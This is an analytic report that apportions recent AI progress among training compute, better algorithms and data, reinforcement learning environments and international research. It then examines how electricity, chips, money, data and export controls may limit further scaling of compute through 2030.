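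Compute can explain most of the difference between models in a given year but little of the change from one year to the next. Suppose two laboratories use the same methods, but one has 100 times the compute. Compute then explains the whole gap between their models. If both keep their compute constant the next year and their methods become six times as efficient, the better methods explain all of their improvement, while compute still explains the gap.

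This explains only part of the disagreement, because Mertens and colleagues also compared models over time. But they relied on public estimates, while Kaplan has his company's records. They and Kaplan also describe different periods. The MIT data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models. When the researchers added those models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. GPT-4.5 was also an unusual endpoint, since OpenAI improved it mainly through a very large pretraining run.

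The share of progress that comes from compute can therefore vary widely between developers. If a company's training compute doubles in a year while its software efficiency grows sixfold, compute accounts for 28% of its progress. If a rival increases compute fivefold with the same software gain, compute accounts for 47%. Anthropic may have been closer to the first case in 2026, but the growth of its training runs is not public.

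### Whether laboratories with more compute also have better methods

Both sides' statistics have a further problem because laboratories choose how much compute to use, often after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out how this affects estimates of software progress.

These estimates of software's contribution are too low if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, and too high if laboratories with less compute have better ones. To illustrate the second case, Whitfill supposes that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and can release the leading model without a huge training run, so it has little reason to pay for one. Large runs then look less effective than they are, and an analyst credits software with too much of the progress.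 Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this scenario, since most of its 2026 models used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for xAI's Grok 4.

Whitfill estimates the size of the bias from the exponent for training data in the loss formula. The exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods constant, but the 2024 study that estimated a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency found about 0.04. The rate of software progress is the trend over time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for this reduces the threefold gain to 13% a year and raises compute's share from 59% to 93%.

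Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. The two exponents could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes its low value to the size of the models in its data. Whitfill's simulations show that the bias could be large in either direction. When he set true progress at 45% a year, the standard estimation method gave 93% if better methods tended to go with smaller datasets and 16.5% if they tended to go with larger ones, with a correlation of 0.5 in each case. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

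Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Patel and Han tested old and new training recipes and text, and found a software gain of about 1.9-fold a year. If that also held for large models, compute would account for 72% of progress. Their tests used tiny training runs and left out post-training, so software probably contributed more than this. Their results are hard to reconcile with a software gain of only 13% a year.

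The MIT study partly corrects for the bias by estimating a separate effect for each developer, which controls for lasting differences between them. But if a developer saves its best data and methods for its largest models, the study still overestimates compute's contribution.

### Where simulated practice fits

Analysts do not count simulated environments separately in these calculations. They count the computation a model performs while practicing in the environments as training compute, if they count it at all. The choice of environments and the quality of the graders fall under software, while Epoch AI's essay groups spending on environments with spending on data. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心, but there is no public estimate of how much they have improved its models.

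Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on Epoch's index and by 40% on METR's time horizon. These figures give a rough idea of how much environments and related changes could have contributed. If progress would otherwise have continued at its old pace, the acceleration accounts for 47% of later gains on the index and 29% of those in the logarithm of the time horizon. These shares combine the effects of reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and longer answers. They could be too low, because OpenAI's progress might have slowed without the new techniques, given that its pretraining loss was almost flat at the time.

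Epoch AI's essay also cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought the equivalent of a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on science and maths benchmarks. Training compute takes about 17 months to increase tenfold if it grows fivefold a year. Reasoning training was therefore a big step for these subjects, but the estimate is weak evidence of its effect on work that is harder to check.

He and colleagues came closest to isolating the environments themselves, but nobody has published a similar test on a leading model.

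Each input's contribution is different outside language models. AlphaZero learned entirely from simulated games and needed a great deal of compute to learn much from them, so there is no useful way to split the credit between simulation and compute. For recent robot models, simulation probably contributed less than pretraining and real demonstrations did.

### Where international research fits

Methods from abroad also count as software. The closest published measure of their contribution is the MIT study's estimate of progress common to all developers, which raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the study's first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and software efficiency sixfold in total, common methods would account for about 36% of the combined gain.

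This is a rough upper limit on what a typical developer gained during those years from new methods that spread across borders, because it also includes gains from independent discoveries and methods from the developer's own country. But the estimate would exclude methods that only some companies adopted, as well as the Transformer, which every developer already used. The yearly rate is also uncertain, because nearly all the common progress appeared between the first and second periods, and the study found none between the second and third.

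Shared methods mattered more for small models. The training compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared methods contributed about as much to this drop as the developers' own methods.

Joint research across borders is harder still to place, because no one has connected it to a measured gain in model capability.

### Ranking the inputs

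The table orders the inputs by how well the evidence supports an estimate of each one's contribution. The rows overlap, so the percentages should not add up to 100.

| Input | Likely size | Evidence that it helps | Evidence for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 40–60% of growth in effective compute; possibly less at Anthropic in 2026 | Very strong, from controlled experiments | Moderate |
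| Better data and algorithms | About 40–60%, possibly more in 2026 | Strong, from controlled experiments | Weak for large models and post-training |
| Reinforcement learning in environments, with longer answers | Perhaps 29–47% of capability gains since 2024 | Strong, especially for maths and code | Weak, because the parts arrived together |
| Compute for experiments | Probably large, but it works through better methods | Moderate | Weak |
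| Methods from other countries | Up to about a third for a typical developer | Strong for individual techniques | Very weak |

Ranking the inputs only by the size of their effects would be less certain. Software and training compute are too close to rank using industry-wide figures, though software probably contributed more at Anthropic in 2026. Reinforcement learning could rank almost as high as either, but part of its effect is already counted in both. International research most likely ranks below all three for the leading developers, and much higher for developers who start late and have little compute.

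## Limits on further scaling of compute

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of 2031 would use about 3,000 times as much as the largest run of 2026. A shortage of electricity, chips, money, time or training text could hold back a run of that size. Experiments need most of the same resources, so a shortage could also slow the search for better methods.

### Electricity

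A data centre can't run its chips until the grid or an on-site generator can power them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). This projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in the agency's November 2026 outlook (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026, in Carbon Brief). Earlier in the year, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 and that AI-focused data centres would triple their use from 2025.

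Tripling electricity use in five years is slow compared with the growth of training runs. If chips also did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, all AI data centres together would do about 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. Training runs can grow faster than this total for a while by taking a larger share of it. The highest estimate of training compute for any model so far, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, is about 4% of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year at 40% of peak speed. But a run that used all of a company's chips for a year would leave none for experiments or customers.

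The main difficulty is getting electricity to the right place in time. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. According to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook, planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. Companies won't build all of these data centres. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years.

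Some developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating power from gas on site. The IEA estimates that this could supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, so it isn't clear that on-site gas is faster for large projects.

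Flexible grid connections may help more. A data centre that agrees to cut its power use when the grid is strained can often connect before the grid operator has built new lines. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* finds that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term. These projects include solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres, so AI would get only part of that capacity.

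### Chips and memory

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor and join them on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. If this memory or packaging capacity runs short, they can't turn all their processors into finished AI chips.

Memory became scarce within about six months, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC estimates supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. AI companies can outbid makers of phones and computers, but if they already have half of the supply, buying the rest would only double their share. Further growth needs new factories, which take years to build.

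Developers can also design models that need less memory, as DeepSeek did with latent attention. Such savings let the same number of chips serve more users, though training also needs memory for other things.

### Money

The IEA reports that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The Next Web reports that by October 2026 the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. Companies can cover the difference by borrowing or selling shares, but then the pace of construction depends on whether investors still expect AI to pay off.

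The cost of a single training run could become a problem within a few years. At about $140 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.3 billion. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $200 billion after four years, more than a quarter of these companies' total expected capital spending in 2026.

Rising revenue is the best reason to think developers could pay for much larger runs, even if not for one of that size. Major model providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over a year, according to the IEA. If that growth continues, investors will probably keep lending. If it slows while costs are still rising, a shortage of money could limit scaling before a shortage of electricity does.

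### Long runs and the movement of data

A developer short of chips could train for longer, but it would be using the chips and methods available when the run began. For a run of *T* years, the number of operations grows in proportion to *T*, while progress during the run makes each one worth less by a factor of e^(−gT), where *g* is the yearly growth rate of chip performance per dollar and software efficiency together. For a fixed rate of spending,

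effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and software threefold, the best length is about eight months. If software improves sixfold, it is less than six. Faster progress in methods therefore makes very long runs less attractive.

Epoch AI's limit of about nine months on training runs is in the same range. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute has to come from using more chips and faster chips. If both continued at their average rates since 2018, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. Developers can ease the limit by adding newer chips partway through a run or by continuing to train an existing model, as in reinforcement learning.

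Adding chips also has a limit, because they can't work independently. The chips divide the model and the text among themselves, and they must combine their adjustments to the weights before the next training step begins. They also exchange results within a step, since each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. More chips can process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, extra text hardly improves the adjustment.

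Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens, with 60 million in each step. The run needs about 1.7 million steps, so each can take at most 14 seconds if training is to finish in nine months. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with a hundred times the compute should use ten times as many tokens. If the number of tokens per step can't increase, each step can then take only 1.4 seconds, and the chips have to exchange more data in that time because the model is larger. Faster links between chips would help, as would training methods that work with more tokens per step.

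This coordination also strains the power supply, because thousands of chips start and pause computing at the same time. The IEA describes repeated swings in power demand of more than half the servers' rated load within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and data centres may have 20–25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

### Human text

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the estimate for text quality and for training on the same text several times, and expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

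The training compute this stock can support depends on the size of the model. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 29 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. For a heavily overtrained model, at 200 tokens per parameter, the same stock would support only 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times that estimate.

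Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage of text because the model learns from its own attempts. Synthetic text can also help, but developers need more compute to produce it. Generating the text with a model of the same size adds about a third to the compute used for training. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as the training itself. Bengio and colleagues still name data, along with energy, as a bottleneck that could slow progress before 2030.

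### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared most of these limits in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It would need about 6 gigawatts of power. The table shows their range for each limit and how conditions have changed since.

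| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Tighter: long waits for grid connections and turbines |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Mixed: many large sites planned, but grids are short of capacity |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Tighter: memory shortage until at least the end of 2027 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Somewhat easier: more reinforcement learning and synthetic text |
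| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | No clear change |

A six-gigawatt training run would need an eighth of the capacity of the 93 large AI sites, which average about half a gigawatt each. A developer would have to link about 11 average sites or build one far larger than most of them. The world will probably have enough power for such a run, but it is less certain that one company can secure that much of it.

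The open question in 2024 was whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that a training run of this size would require. Companies are now spending on that scale, but across many data centres and uses.

The largest runs have recently grown more slowly than the forecast requires. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is less than double that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would now require growth of about 3.8-fold a year. Physical limits are probably not the only reason for the slower growth. Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with much smaller runs, so developers may have found better uses for their chips than one enormous run.

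### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by software efficiency *A*:

Y = F(A × C).

Software efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

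Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. With fixed experimental compute, each further percentage gain takes longer. Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing compute, and over time the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. A slowdown in compute growth affects the horizon through both smaller training runs and slower improvement in methods.

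If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ stayed constant. If it continues to do so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

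Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. They estimated most of the models' horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well, so doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by about 37%. However, the gains seemed to level off in the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

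One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, the company's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years, while a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by only about two.

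A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown and every 14 months after. A milestone four doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone and is delayed longer.

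The forecast is sensitive to whether extra compute keeps helping as much as before. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall with scale, as their data weakly suggested, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model mattered much less, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

Recent progress has already cast doubt on the model's starting point. METR's time horizon began growing faster in late 2024, and Anthropic's progress later sped up without faster growth in its training compute. The model could still fit Anthropic's case if R&D compute grew faster, as Tadepalli argues it probably did. Otherwise, something besides compute can change the rate of progress, and a slowdown in compute might delay the milestones by less than the model predicts.

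### Whether methods can improve on fixed compute

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a software intelligence explosion by assuming that experiments are the only input to better methods. In their model, progress would continue more slowly if compute stopped growing. They estimate that software efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. If β is 1 and experimental compute stays fixed, efficiency rises 2.3-fold in the first year and about sevenfold over five years, compared with 525-fold over five years on the old trend.

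The outlook changes if AI systems can supply research labour. With the figures Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, efficiency on fixed compute grows at 0.64 times the growth rate of research labour. Sustaining a 3.5-fold yearly efficiency gain would therefore require research labour to grow about sevenfold each year. OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, so AI would have to supply nearly all the increase.

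AI systems that do research also need chips. If doubling software efficiency only let the same chips run twice as many of these systems, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. To sustain growth, each doubling would have to nearly triple the amount of useful research labour. That could happen if the models also became better researchers, but there is no good measurement of how much better they would become.

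Writing for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago combined three past improvements that help at any scale and cut the compute needed by a GPT-2-style model about 3.5-fold. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical efficiency gain to methods that need large amounts of compute to show their value, mainly the Transformer and its variants. The experiments used a model with only 165 million parameters and left out post-training.

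Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. If total compute were fixed, experiments could stay at their present size. That is large enough to reveal many methods that depend on scale, but not those that work only in larger runs.

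Anthropic made progress in 2026 without record-sized training runs, but it was still buying far more compute each year, so its progress doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. In that case, progress would probably slow less than proportionally, because AI now does some of the research. But no leading developer has had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long, so there is little evidence that AI labour could fully make up for the lack of additional compute.

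### Export controls on chips

US export controls limit some developers' access to computing power. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it restricts exports of the equipment for making them. The first rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. The US government extended the rules to the H800 in October 2023 and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

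In January 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its rules on sales of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It began to review these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It kept the stricter policy for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong model, but it is poor evidence that they had no effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Josephson points out that the methods behind V3 work best at large scale. He expects controls to slow the discovery and testing of such methods but not to halt progress.

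The lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a country that always has a tenth of its rival's compute stays about 17 months behind if compute grows fivefold a year. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which would correspond to about 40% as much compute. The real difference in compute may be larger, because Chinese developers can adopt American methods and allegedly train on American models' outputs. The calculation also can't separate export controls from other reasons for having fewer chips, such as less investment.

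The controls may be working even if the lag stays constant, because Chinese developers might have caught up without them. The lag would widen every year if the controls made China's compute grow more slowly than America's, but public models show no clear sign of a widening lag so far. Trade restrictions can also limit American developers. The IEA reports that some restrictions have targeted batteries and the minerals used in power electronics, and that data centres depend on a few producers, notably China, for critical inputs.
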